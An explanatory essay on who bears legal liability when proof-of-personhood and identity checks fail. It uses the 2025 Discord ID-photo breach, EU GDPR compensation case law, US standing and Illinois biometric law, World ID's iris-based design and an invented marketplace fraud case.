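# Who is liable when proof-of-personhood and identity checks fail

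## How personhood checks work, how they fail and what liability means

A personhood check is a test that an online service uses to try to establish that a user is a real human, whether or not it also learns who that person is. Examples include the warped letters that websites once made visitors type, the selfie video that a social network may demand before it lets an account keep posting, and the passport scan that a bank takes from a new customer. When a check fails, someone can lose money, privacy or access to an account. Liability is the legal duty to answer for such a loss, usually by paying for it.

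Fake accounts are much older than generative AI. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, bots sent nearly 18 million. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) cite that episode in *Personhood credentials* and argue that AI makes the problem worse. AI-run accounts are harder to tell from people because they can write, show a face and browse the web much as people do. They are also cheap, whereas the cost of human labour used to keep most deception small or crude. Larkin and DiResta (2026) observe in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* that identity checks used to serve mainly to keep intruders out of other people's accounts, but services now also use them to separate humans from bots.

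Most services try to spot bots by watching how accounts behave, but Fortune (2026) reported that detection systems count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known signature, which leaves out AI agents that browse like people. Platforms have therefore begun asking users to verify that they are human. Reddit announced in March 2026 that accounts with signs of automation would have to "verify humanness". In July Meta launched a free badge for Facebook users who pass a selfie check, and by October X was sending what it calls liveness checks to accounts it suspected of being bots.

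### The main kinds of check

The CAPTCHA is the puzzle most people know. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes its premise as economic, in that the task is easy for a person but hard for software, which makes it expensive to register accounts by the thousand. That worked while software was bad at reading distorted images. According to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), a paper about new puzzles built from text pictures and overlapping voices, models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have little trouble with text and image CAPTCHAs. Even when CAPTCHAs kept software out, they couldn't show that two accounts belonged to different people, since one person can solve many of them.

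Banks and a growing number of platforms ask users for a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software looks for signs of forgery in the document, compares its photo with the selfie or video, and tests for liveness, meaning that a living person is at the camera rather than a picture or recording. The bank or platform usually buys this service from a verification vendor. Larkin and DiResta found that ID.me, a large American vendor that reports more than 157 million users, keeps the scans and face data in a central database and passes on only the details its client asked for. Adler and colleagues object that the method collects far more data than a service needs if it only wants to know that a user is a real person.

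Lighter checks don't require an identity document. Facebook compares a video selfie with the user's existing profile photos (Meta, *Introducing Facebook Verified*, 2026). X accepts a selfie video or the face or fingerprint lock on the user's phone, and plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). Reddit relies for now on the phone's face lock and on passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device (Engadget, *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*). These checks are quick and expose little personal information, but they don't prove much. A phone lock shows that the phone's usual user is probably holding it, and it doesn't stop that user from owning several phones or running several accounts.

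Iris scans aim to establish uniqueness, which is harder. An operator converts the pattern of the iris into a code, compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled, and refuses anyone who tries to enroll again. The private issuer World ID works this way. This is a proof of personhood, because it shows that an account belongs to one unique human. A system can have many more IDs than people it has checked. Humanity Protocol, a Hong Kong company that scans palms, reported more than 8 million IDs, but its founder later confirmed that just under one million of them were verifiably human.

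State digital identity is based on government records. An Estonian can use the national identity card to sign a contract online, and can look up who has viewed their data. The card identifies the signer, which banks need, but this gives anonymous forums and users who distrust the state a reason to look for an alternative.

### A personhood credential, step by step

A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else about them. Adler and colleagues set two requirements for it. The issuer, which checks people and hands out the credentials, must give each person at most one. The holder's use of the credential must also be untraceable, even by the issuer.

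Suppose a tax office issues personhood credentials. An applicant enrols with evidence that at some point involved the physical world, such as a passport that someone had to apply for in person, because AI systems cannot appear in person. The office checks that it has not already given this person a credential, then issues one. In a common design, the applicant's phone first generates a secret random number, *s*, and the office signs a scrambled version of it without seeing *s*.

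Later the holder wants to join a dating site. The phone computes a pseudonym for that site:

*P* = *H*(*s*, name of the site)

Here *H* is a one-way function, so anyone who has *s* can compute *P* at once, but nobody can work back from *P* to *s*. The phone sends *P* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This one shows that the issuer signed some secret number and that the phone computed *P* from that same number. The site learns only that a real person with a valid credential has arrived.

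The same *s* and site name always give the same *P*, so if the holder tries to open a second account, the site recognizes the pseudonym and any ban on it still applies. A forum gets a different *P* from the same phone. The forum and the dating site cannot match the two pseudonyms even if they pool their records, and the tax office cannot help them because it never had *s*.

Each issuer may give a person only one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body can decide who counts as a person online. They accept that one person may then hold three accounts on a site that recognises three issuers. They also want credentials to expire or need regular renewal, so that a stolen or sold one does not work for ever.

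This privacy makes it harder for people harmed by a credential holder to sue, because they need a named defendant and the credential does not provide a name. The dating site can ban the pseudonym, but it cannot tell a defrauded user who is behind it.

### Who is involved, and what goes wrong

A personhood or identity check involves a user, who takes the check; a verification vendor or issuer, which carries it out; and a relying party, the platform, bank or employer that acts on the result. A vendor normally reports the result to the client that ordered the check, while an issuer gives the user a credential to show to many services. There is often also an outside victim, who had no part in the check but trusted its result, or whose name someone else used to pass it.

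In small systems one company may fill two of these roles, as Meta does with its badge. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, instead prefers outside tools that "keep a distance between verification and Reddit itself", as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* quotes him. That distance is good for privacy, but when something breaks, the company that caused the failure may be one the user has never knowingly dealt with.

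The most obvious failure is a data leak. Thieves can steal stored passport scans and face images, and the victims are people who did what the service asked. They cannot change their faces, and replacing a passport takes time and money. A check that runs entirely on the user's phone leaves much less data to steal.

Spoofing means passing a check with a false face, document or signal. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could produce a convincing selfie of a person with a matching driving licence, and they urged standards bodies to reconsider how much confidence a remote selfie deserves. A spoofed check mostly harms the person who trusted the verified account and the person whose document the fraudster copied.

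In identity lending, a real person passes the check and then lets someone else, or an AI system, use the result. Bot operators have long paid people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs, and Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do the same with credentials if services don't limit how often each one can be used. The check itself works, and the vendor can truthfully say it saw a living person with a genuine document, so it is difficult to call its work defective.

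Attackers can also gain control of an issuer's systems or keys. An issuer signs each credential with a secret key, and a thief who copies that key can make credentials for people who do not exist, which will look valid to every relying party. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because they show only that a credential carries the issuer's signature; as Larkin and DiResta put it, they "don't erase the need to trust the underlying issuance process". The remedy is to cancel the key, which also cancels the credentials of honest holders. A dishonest issuer could do the same damage.

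The last kind of failure is rejecting a real person. Faces and fingers change with age, and national biometric systems have locked people out for that reason. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of around 850 million people who have no official identity document. Others lose the phone that held their credential. Reddit may restrict an account that does not pass a check. Usually no money has gone missing, so the loss is hard to value, but someone who cannot access benefits or a bank account may be worse off than the victim of a small fraud.

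### Five kinds of liability

Lawyers have several routes for moving a loss from one party to another, and the same failure can open more than one of them.

Contract is the simplest basis for liability: a party that breaks its promise compensates the other. A contract generally binds only those who made it, so a user can hold a platform to its terms but usually has no contractual claim against the vendor the platform hired. Liability also depends heavily on wording. Meta states that its badge does not guarantee a user's trustworthiness, which narrows what anyone can later claim the company promised. Consumer law limits how far such wording can go.

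A claimant can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. In principle, this lets a stranger sue a careless vendor, but such claims are hard to win when the loss is purely financial. English courts, for example, seldom allow them between strangers unless the defendant had in some way taken on responsibility towards the claimant.

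Statutory compensation is a right to payment created by legislation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. The victim needs no contract, and the statute may reduce what they have to prove. But a statute covers only the harms its drafters had in mind, so a law about personal data may not help someone who lost money to a stranger with a false badge.

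A regulatory fine is a penalty that a public authority imposes on a company for breaking a rule. **The money goes to the state, not to the victim.** If a company leaks a million passport scans and pays a €10 million fine, the people whose scans leaked receive nothing unless they bring their own claims or the authority separately obtains redress for them. The authority's findings may help them prove a claim, but the size of the fine doesn't affect what they receive.

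A loss-allocation rule fixes in advance who bears a certain kind of loss, often regardless of fault. In many countries, for example, a bank must refund a card payment that the customer never authorised. The bank may then try to recover the money from someone else, a claim lawyers call recourse. These rules give victims a quick and fairly certain remedy if their case meets the rule's definition, but victims whose case falls outside it, even narrowly, still have to prove fault.

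### Ana, Ben and the marketplace

An invented case combines most of these pieces. Ana, who lives in the EU, wants to buy something from a private seller on an online marketplace. Reassured by the "verified person" badge on the seller's profile, she orders her bank to transfer €8,000, but the goods never arrive.

The seller had obtained the badge using an AI-made face and a scan of a passport belonging to a man named Ben. The marketplace's verification vendor had compared the two and passed them. The bank account that received Ana's money was also opened with an artificial face and Ben's passport, so the bank's records lead to Ben too. Whoever controlled the account has emptied it.

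A month later, the marketplace's vendor has a data leak. Ana had verified herself on the marketplace too, and the stolen files include her own passport scan.

Real badges are similar to this one. Meta shows its badge on Marketplace listings to indicate that a real person is behind them. In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge* (2026), written for the UK campaign group Clean Up The Internet, Babbs and Stewardson point out that the check appears to compare two likenesses supplied by the user, with no independent source, and that Meta has stated no limit on how many accounts one face may verify. Ana's marketplace was stricter because it asked for a passport, but this also meant that its vendor held passport data it could lose.

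Ana has a contract with the marketplace and another with her own bank, but none with the vendor or the bank that received her money. Ben never had an account on the marketplace and has no contract with any of these companies.

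## The Discord breach of 2025: who answers for leaked identity documents

Ana's passport scan leaked from a company she had never chosen to deal with. In autumn 2025, much the same happened to tens of thousands of users of Discord, a chat service popular with gamers that has more than 200 million monthly users. Discord had recently started checking some users' ages, for instance in the UK, where a new law required it. Users who disputed the result could send customer support a photo of their passport or driving licence, and attackers obtained a large number of those photos.

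### What happened, and who blames whom

According to Discord's *Notice of Data Incident*, a letter to affected users that Massachusetts has put online, an outsider got into its customer service platform between 20 and 22 September 2025 through "a compromised vendor device". Discord shut the intruder out on 22 September, learned on 25 September that they had reached users' data, and began emailing people on 3 October. Besides the ID photos, the intruder could see names, contact details, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff. The intruder wanted to extort a ransom.

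Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) put the number of users whose ID photos may have leaked at about 70,000. SecurityWeek's *Customer Service Firm 5CA Denies Responsibility for Discord Data Breach* reported that the attackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million identity documents. Discord counted people, some of whom may have sent more than one image, but that can't explain the gap, since each user would have had to send about thirty documents on average. The attackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to extort money, and Discord has a reason to count narrowly, though it must also be able to defend its number to regulators.

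The attackers have certainly published at least some of the material. *The Discord Hack is Every User's Worst Nightmare* describes how a 404 Media reporter joined the attackers' Telegram channel and watched them post users' data, which a source with knowledge of the breach confirmed was real. In its letter, Discord tells users that it has found no evidence of misuse that might harm them. Courts in different countries disagree on whether publication is itself a harm.

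Discord said that this was "not a breach of Discord" and blamed 5CA, an outside firm that handled support requests for it. 5CA denied this. In its *Holding Statement Regarding Security Incident*, which does not name the client, 5CA said that nobody had hacked its systems and attributed the incident to the "human error" of one employee, who had obtained information that someone then used to enter the client's ticketing system, the software that stores support requests. 5CA could not yet rule out that the employee had cooperated with the attackers. Zendesk, whose ticketing software the attackers reportedly entered, told SecurityWeek that its products had no flaw and its systems were intact.

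These accounts conflict less than the companies' tone suggests. In all of them, the stolen records were in a ticketing system that served Discord, and in both Discord's account and 5CA's, the breach came through 5CA's staff. In its letter to users, Discord calls the system "our customer service platform", which fits poorly with its public position that the breach was someone else's. The companies do contradict each other about the identity documents. Discord said its vendor used the ID photos to review age appeals, while 5CA said it handles no government IDs, or pictures of them, for any client. Unless another contractor reviewed the appeals, one of these statements is wrong.

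The photos leaked from a support desk, not from a company that specialises in checking documents. The desk handled appeals from people who disputed the ordinary age check, and it ended up with the most sensitive files. A platform can choose an age check that stores nothing and still accumulate passport photos through appeals.

Specialist vendors have had exposures too. In June 2024 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, an Israeli vendor whose clients have included TikTok, Uber and X, had been available online for more than a year. The login details gave access to a logging system with links to images of people's identity documents. AU10TIX said it saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. In February 2026 outsiders found front-end files, the code that a site sends to a visitor's browser, belonging to Persona, a vendor that Discord had been testing. Discord said that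 only a small number of users had taken part in the test and that their information could be stored for up to seven days (Fortune, 2026). Exposed code may help an attacker, but nobody can claim compensation for it unless personal data was exposed as well.

### Lawsuits and regulators

The first users sued within days. The law firm Lynch Carpenter filed *Uceta v. Discord, Inc* (2025) in a federal court in California on 7 October 2025. It is a proposed class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. Jacqueline Uceta, a Florida resident, sued Discord but not 5CA or Zendesk. She alleges negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment. She argues that Discord had to protect the data, whoever it hired, because it collected the data as a condition of using its service.

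She lists her injuries as the time she spent checking her accounts, the lost value of her personal information, her loss of privacy and the higher risk of future fraud. She does not list any fraud that has already happened. She wants lifetime identity-theft protection for everyone affected, while Discord's letter offers twelve months of credit monitoring. She also accuses Discord of knowing about the breach from 20 September and taking nearly a month to tell users, but the dates in her complaint give a delay of thirteen days.

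At least two more suits followed, according to Briefly's *SF tech company hit with 3 straight lawsuits after wild month*, and plaintiffs were already disagreeing about whom to blame. The article quotes an allegation that the breach would not have happened if "Discord or Zendesk" had kept their security promises.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was making enquiries by mid-October (Hersey, 2025, *5CA latest to deny involvement in Discord govt ID data breach*). The public has learned little about them. In February 2026, the ICO withheld details of a breach that Discord had reported, without naming the breach, when it responded to a request for information (ICO, 2026, *IC-472883-W2L4*). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner also opened an investigation into the Discord breach (RTHK, 2025, *Privacy office probes Qantas, Discord data breaches*) and later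 found that it had affected about 27,500 local accounts (Li, 2025, *Discord data breach affects 27,500 Hong Kong users, regulator says*). Unless Hong Kong supplied more than a third of all the ID photos, that total must include many people whose messages or contact details leaked without an ID photo.

Discord has paid a fine over data protection before. The EDPB, the body in which the EU's data regulators cooperate, summarizes the French decision of November 2022 in *The French SA fines DISCORD EUR 800.000* (2023). The decision covered Discord's security and how long it kept data, among other things. Regulators can also order a company to stop collecting data or to delete it, as several have done with World ID's iris scans. Florida's attorney general sued Discord in October 2026 over its child-safety claims and age verification, a dispute about the promises Discord made to parents (McConvey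 (2026), *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’*). A European user whose passport is on Telegram needs to bring a compensation claim to get any money.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets a victim claim compensation from the controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, or from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Discord is the controller because it decided to check ages and to accept ID photos on appeal, and the French regulator treated it as one in 2022. 5CA and Zendesk worked for Discord and would normally be processors. 5CA's claim that it does not handle identity documents may not help it much, because its staff had access to a system that held them and the GDPR counts consulting data as processing.

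The claimant then has to show that someone broke the GDPR. A theft alone does not prove this, because Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, and a determined attacker can get past good security. An outsider would have almost no chance of proving that a company's security was inadequate, since the evidence is inside the company. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in case C-340/21, decided in December 2023, after hackers had published the Bulgarian tax agency's data on more than six million people. The court held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate.

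Article 82 exempts a company from liability if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The court has read those words strictly. The Bulgarian agency could not avoid liability merely because criminals had caused the damage. In case C-741/21, decided in April 2024, the German legal publisher juris had kept sending a lawyer advertising after he objected, and it blamed an employee who had not followed instructions. The court found that defence insufficient too. So Discord cannot simply blame the hackers, and "human error" by one employee is a weak defence for anyone involved in the breach.

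A processor has narrower liability than a controller. It is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The security duties in Article 32 also bind processors, so 5CA's liability would depend on whether it properly controlled its employee's device and access. Zendesk might well avoid liability if it is right that nobody broke into its systems or exploited a flaw in its products.

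Discord's liability is less clear if it can show that it chose 5CA carefully, gave it proper instructions and supervised it. For fines, the Court of Justice held in case C-683/21 (December 2023) that a regulator can penalise a controller for what a processor did on its behalf, unless the processor was pursuing its own purposes or acting in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to. For compensation, the words "not in any way responsible" leave a careful controller some room to avoid liability. I think Discord has little such room, because by the companies' own accounts the documents were in a system that Discord called its own, and Discord let an outside firm's staff into it.

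If a court finds both Discord and 5CA responsible, Article 82(4) makes each of them liable for the entire damage, so the user can sue whichever is easier to sue without working out who was more at fault. If the court awards the user €300 and the fair split is 20% to the platform and 80% to the contractor, the platform pays the user €300 and can then recover €240 from the contractor under Article 82(5). A cap on liability in the contract between the two companies may reduce what the platform recovers, but not what the user receives.

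### What a leak is worth in Europe

Most people whose documents leak never lose money that they can trace to the leak. Whether Article 82 helps them depends on what counts as damage when nothing has happened yet beyond the leak itself.

The Court of Justice first ruled on compensation for GDPR breaches in May 2023, in case C-300/21. The Austrian postal service had used statistics to guess people's political leanings, and a man it had linked to a particular party claimed €1,000 because this upset him. The court held that a claimant must show actual damage, not just a breach of the GDPR, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. National courts set the amount, which must compensate the claimant in full and must not punish the company.

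The Bulgarian case added that fear of misuse can count as damage even if no misuse has occurred, provided that the national court finds the fear well founded. But in case C-687/21, from January 2024, the court refused to count a purely hypothetical risk. A shop had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back within about half an hour, and nobody had read the data. The risk to Discord's users is far from hypothetical, because criminals took their documents and then posted some of them.

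Case C-182/22, decided in June 2024, is the closest to Discord's on its facts. Two customers of the German investment app Scalable Capital had supplied personal details and copies of their identity cards to open accounts, and unknown thieves took the data. The court held that "identity theft" requires someone to have actually used the stolen identity, but that compensation does not depend on identity theft. Identity theft makes the harm more serious, but a customer whose identity nobody has used can still claim for the lesser harm.

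Germany's Federal Court of Justice then gave a rough figure for that lesser harm in its judgment of 18 November 2024 (VI ZR 10/24). The case concerned a leak of data on some 533 million Facebook users, whose profiles strangers had matched to phone numbers and published. The claimant wanted at least €1,000. A court in Bonn had awarded €250, and the appeal court in Cologne nothing. The Federal Court held that losing control of one's data is itself damage, even without proof of fear or misuse. It sent the case back, adding that it would see no objection to an award of around €100.

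That figure concerned phone numbers and basic profile details. The judges said courts should consider how sensitive the data are, who has received them, how long the loss of control has lasted and whether the person can regain control. They suggested the cost of regaining control, for example by changing a phone number, as one guide. For a passport, this would mean considering the fee and the time needed to replace it, but the guide doesn't work for a face because a face can't be replaced.

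Rulings in 2025 followed the same approach. In September, the Court of Justice ruled on a bank that had sent details of a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person (case C-655/23). It held that negative feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant shows that the breach caused them. The UK, where many of Discord's age checks took place, still applies a version of the GDPR. In August, its Court of Appeal decided *Farley v Paymaster*, in which a pension administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The court held that there was no threshold of seriousness and that the officers did not have to prove that anyone had opened the envelopes, but any fear they relied on had to be well founded.

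All this makes claims easy to state but hardly worth bringing individually. At €100 each, 70,000 people would be owed €7 million, which would matter to a company, but €100 is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. An EU directive of 2020 therefore requires member states to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers. In December 2024, Germany's federation of consumer organisations used such a procedure against Meta over the Facebook leak.

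### Suing in the United States

American plaintiffs can already sue as a group, but in federal court they must first show standing, which requires a concrete injury.

The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the court allowed those people to claim damages. The other 6,332 had the same false flag in their files, but no business had seen it in the period at issue, and the court held that they had suffered no concrete harm. A risk of future harm can justify a court order to prevent that harm, but it does not on its own support a claim for damages.

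Uceta's list of injuries relies heavily on future risk, so Discord has an obvious argument that she lacks standing. She can cite a 2018 case about the shoe retailer Zappos, in which the federal appeals court that covers California held that the theft of sensitive data could itself create enough risk for standing, although defendants argue that *TransUnion* has overtaken that decision. Publication of the stolen data also strengthens the case for standing. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a former employee sue after a ransomware gang had posted her data on the dark web. Discord users whose IDs appeared on Telegram are therefore better placed than users whose files the attackers only copied. A European court would probably award both groups some compensation.

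Having standing to sue does not mean a plaintiff's claims will succeed. In 2026, a Missouri federal judge found that customers had standing to sue over a 2024 breach but dismissed their claims because the facts they alleged did not amount to a legal wrong, as reported in Mealey's *Data Breach Suit Dismissed, But Some Claims Ordered For Arbitration Resolution* (2026). The judge left them free to try again but sent two of them to arbitration, a private procedure in which each person usually has to proceed alone.

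In practice, arbitration clauses may matter more than standing. A California judge held Dropbox users to such a clause in a data breach case because they had clicked "I agree", according to Mealey's *Dropbox Users Must Arbitrate Data Breach Claims After Reconsideration Is Denied* (2026). Discord has also tried to force arbitration in an unrelated lawsuit over a child's death, according to C.A. Goldberg, the law firm representing the family. People whose claims are worth a few dollars usually lose them if they can't bring a class action.

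When classes win, it is typically by settlement, and each member receives little. The settlement over the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which affected about 147 million people, offered up to $125 to those who already had credit monitoring. The fund for these payments was $31 million, and so many people applied that the US Federal Trade Commission warned them to expect far less.

Plaintiffs still sue, but they choose different defendants. In September 2026, plaintiffs filed four proposed class actions against IDScan, a company that scans identity documents, after a dark-web service claimed to hold more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licence records (Abdullahi, 2026, *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*). That figure comes from the people offering the data, and *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan* (Muncaster, 2026) describes IDScan only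 as the company that the victims believe is responsible. Customers of Planet 13, a cannabis retailer that scanned photo IDs at the entrance to its Las Vegas store, sued the retailer instead after images of their IDs allegedly appeared on the dark web (Law360, *Pot Co. Planet 13 Sued Over Alleged ID Scan Data Breach*). American law has no general equivalent of Article 82(4) for data leaks, so a plaintiff who sues the wrong defendant can lose the case.

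### Illinois: fixed sums, and a direct claim against the vendor

Illinois is an exception. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 bars private companies from collecting fingerprints, iris scans or scans of face geometry without first informing the person and getting a written release. It also requires them to take reasonable care in storing the data. Someone whose rights a company violates can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that the person need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

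*Sosa v. Onfido* applied the act to an identity check much like Ana's. Fredy Sosa verified his identity on OfferUp, an online marketplace, by uploading photos of his driving licence and his face. OfferUp's vendor, Onfido, compared the two with face-recognition software. Sosa sued Onfido, alleging that it had never obtained his consent.

Onfido first tried to enforce the arbitration clause in OfferUp's terms. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to let it, because Onfido was not a party to those terms and had no other right to enforce them. In this case, the lack of a contract between user and vendor helped the user. Onfido then argued that the act excludes photographs. In April 2022 the trial judge rejected that argument, ruling that the act may exclude a photograph but covers the face geometry that software extracts from it. The judge decided only whether Sosa's allegations,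 if true, amounted to a violation, so the ruling did not establish that Onfido had broken the law.

The restaurant chain White Castle had its employees scan their fingers to get into its computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The state legislature responded by amending the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is valid for the release.

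Judges at first disagreed about whether the amendment covered lawsuits that were already under way. In November 2024 one federal judge in Illinois applied it to a pending case, *Gregg v. Central Transport*, and another declined to do so in *Schwartz v. Supply Network*. For employers with years of daily scans, millions of dollars depended on the answer. It matters much less to a vendor that scans each face once, because there are no repeat scans to multiply the damages. A platform that rechecks its users' faces every month gains more from the cap.

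The act would do little for the victims of the Discord breach. The breach exposed photographs, which Discord says a vendor used to review appeals. Discord does not mention face-recognition software. The act also exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, including most banks. It mainly targets collection without consent. A vendor that skips the consent form owes $1,000 even if it keeps the data secure. If it gets the form signed and then loses the data, it owes a fixed sum only if the victim can show that it failed to take reasonable care.

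### Ana's passport

Ana lives in the EU, so Article 82 governs her claim over the leaked scan. The marketplace is the controller because it decided to verify its users, and its verification vendor is the processor. She can sue either or both in the courts of her own country. The marketplace is the natural choice because she knows who it is and it would have to prove that the measures protecting her scan were appropriate, including its choice and supervision of the vendor. Showing that thieves broke in would not be enough to meet that burden.

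She should be able to recover the cost of a new passport if replacing it is a reasonable response to the theft. She might also get a few hundred euros for the loss of control and any well-founded fear. That is a guess based on the German court's award of €100 for much less sensitive data, and courts elsewhere in the EU may be more or less generous. If both companies are responsible, the marketplace has to pay her in full and can then claim back the vendor's share.

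Ana paid the €8,000 to the false seller a month before the leak, so the leak cannot have caused that loss, and any compensation she wins for the leak of her passport will not cover it.

The worst harm to her may come later. If someone uses the scan next year to borrow money in her name, that will be identity theft under C-182/22, and she can claim for the resulting losses too. She would then have to show that the borrower got the scan from this leak, which could be hard because hotels, landlords and her bank may all hold copies of the same passport. Joint liability does not help her, because it covers only companies involved in the same processing. She would be unwise to accept a quick settlement that gives up future claims.

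If the vendor goes bankrupt after the leak, Ana can still collect full compensation from the marketplace, provided the marketplace shares responsibility. The marketplace is then left with a worthless claim against the vendor.

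## World ID: a private issuer of proof of personhood

Thieves could take Ana's passport scan because the marketplace's vendor had kept it. World ID is meant to check people without keeping anything worth stealing. A machine scans a user's irises once, and the user can then show any participating service that they are a unique human. World, the project behind it, began in 2023 as Worldcoin and gave its own cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who agreed to a scan. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project.

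By April 2026, 18 million people had scanned their irises and used the resulting credentials 150 million times, according to a company executive quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*. Two months later, the same outlet's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported 450 million users, which is hard to believe given the earlier figure of 18 million.

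### From the iris to the proof

The user first installs an app, which generates a random number, the World ID secret, and keeps it on the phone. The user then visits an Orb, a camera device about the size of a football. Tools for Humanity, which builds the Orb, describes the next steps in its *Privacy Policy* (2026). The Orb photographs the face and eyes, and software on the device judges whether a living person is there, not a photo or a screen. It then converts the iris images into an iris code, a string of bits that describes the pattern of the iris.

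Two scans of the same eye never give exactly the same code, because the light and angle vary. Systems of this kind therefore measure the share of bits that differ between two codes. That share is about half for different eyes and far lower for the same eye, so the system rejects a new applicant whose code is too close to one it has already stored.

The operator compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so small error rates add up. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match and *N* people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer is roughly *N* × *p*. With 18 million people enrolled and one false match per billion comparisons, that is 1.8%. The operator can require a closer match before refusing anyone, but then more people will manage to enrol twice.

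Searching for duplicates would normally require a central database of iris codes. World avoids this by splitting each code into shares. For example, one could split the number 7 by giving one party 52 and another −45. Neither number reveals anything alone, but they add up to 7. World's version is more elaborate and lets the parties compare a new code with the old ones without reassembling any code. Independent organisations, including universities, hold the shares, and the system's privacy depends on their not pooling them.

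If the search finds no match, a hash (a scrambled version of the user's secret) goes on a public list. The Orb encrypts the images, the code and the shares, sends them to the phone, and deletes its own copy. It holds the data only for seconds, according to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026).

When a service later asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secret behind one of the hashes on the list, without revealing which. It also sends a number called a nullifier:

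*N* = *f*(user, service, action)

This definition comes from *world id primitives*, the protocol's code documentation on docs.rs. The nullifier resembles the pseudonym in a personhood credential, but its calculation also includes the action. If a marketplace defines "open a seller account" as an action, someone who tries it twice produces the same nullifier both times, so the marketplace can refuse the second attempt. Writing a review would produce a different nullifier, and the marketplace could not use the two numbers to link the reviewer to the seller.

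The service receives proof that the holder of a valid World ID has made a request and has not made it before, but it does not receive a name, a face or an iris code. The basic proof also does not show that the person holding the phone is the one whose eyes the Orb scanned. To check that, World offers Face Auth, which compares a new selfie with the signed Orb images stored on the phone.

### The data that remains

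The design removes the store of passport scans that made the Discord breach so harmful, but Tools for Humanity still has some personal data. It collects users' IP addresses and device details, which it keeps for up to two years, and their phone numbers if they add them. Users may also donate their Orb images to train its software.

People who join Tools for Humanity's research campaigns share much more data. Under its *Privacy Notice* (2026) for research and development, the company may keep iris and face images for up to seven years, along with data from a passport's chip, such as the passport number and date of birth. It deletes these on request. Anyone who stole this data would have much the same material as the Discord attackers, plus iris images.

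### Four parties and one credential

With Discord, the user at least knew which company had asked for the documents. It is harder to say who issues a World ID.

Tools for Humanity makes the Orb and the main apps. Its German subsidiary is the data controller for users in the EU and the UK, and its American parent is the controller elsewhere. The World Foundation, a nonprofit, looks after the protocol, and its own user terms govern the World ID itself. A user therefore deals with two organisations under two sets of terms. Other companies may also build compatible apps and Orbs.

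New users have usually dealt with local Orb operators. According to Brave New Coin's *Worldcoin update*, the project, then still called Worldcoin, said it had no control over what these operators did. A user misled by an operator might therefore have had to seek compensation from a small local business, perhaps one with no money. Courts can disregard such a statement if the company in fact controlled the operators' work.

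The current user terms do not mention operators. Operators may matter less in future because Tools for Humanity announced plans in June 2026 for self-service Orbs and a smaller presence in most countries.

The services that accept the proof are the fourth party. Tools for Humanity describes them as generally independent controllers of whatever personal data they handle. If a dating app that accepts World ID leaks its users' messages, the claim is against the app.

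### What the contracts promise

Under Tools for Humanity's *User Terms and Conditions* (2026), which took effect on 22 July 2026, the company provides its services "as is", without any warranty. The terms exclude indirect losses and limit the company's liability for everything else to the greater of $100 and the fees the user paid in the previous twelve months. World ID is free for its users, so for most of them the limit is $100.

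In the EU and the UK, the $100 limit on liability does not apply to intentional or fraudulent acts, gross negligence, personal injury or death. German law governs contracts with users there, and German courts are strict about standard terms that excuse a company from its main obligations, so a consumer could argue that $100 is too little even for ordinary negligence. The terms name a court in Munich for disputes unless local law does not allow this, and EU consumers can normally sue in their home country.

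Users in the United States and Canada agree to arbitration unless they opt out by email within 30 days. Under Tools for Humanity's *Arbitration Agreement* (2025), a single arbitrator in San Francisco hears each case confidentially, although users with small enough claims may go to small claims court. The agreement bars class actions, but if one law firm brings 75 or more similar claims, the arbitrators handle them in batches. Neither side may demand documents from the other, which could decide a case about a faulty Orb, because only the company has the records that would show what went wrong.

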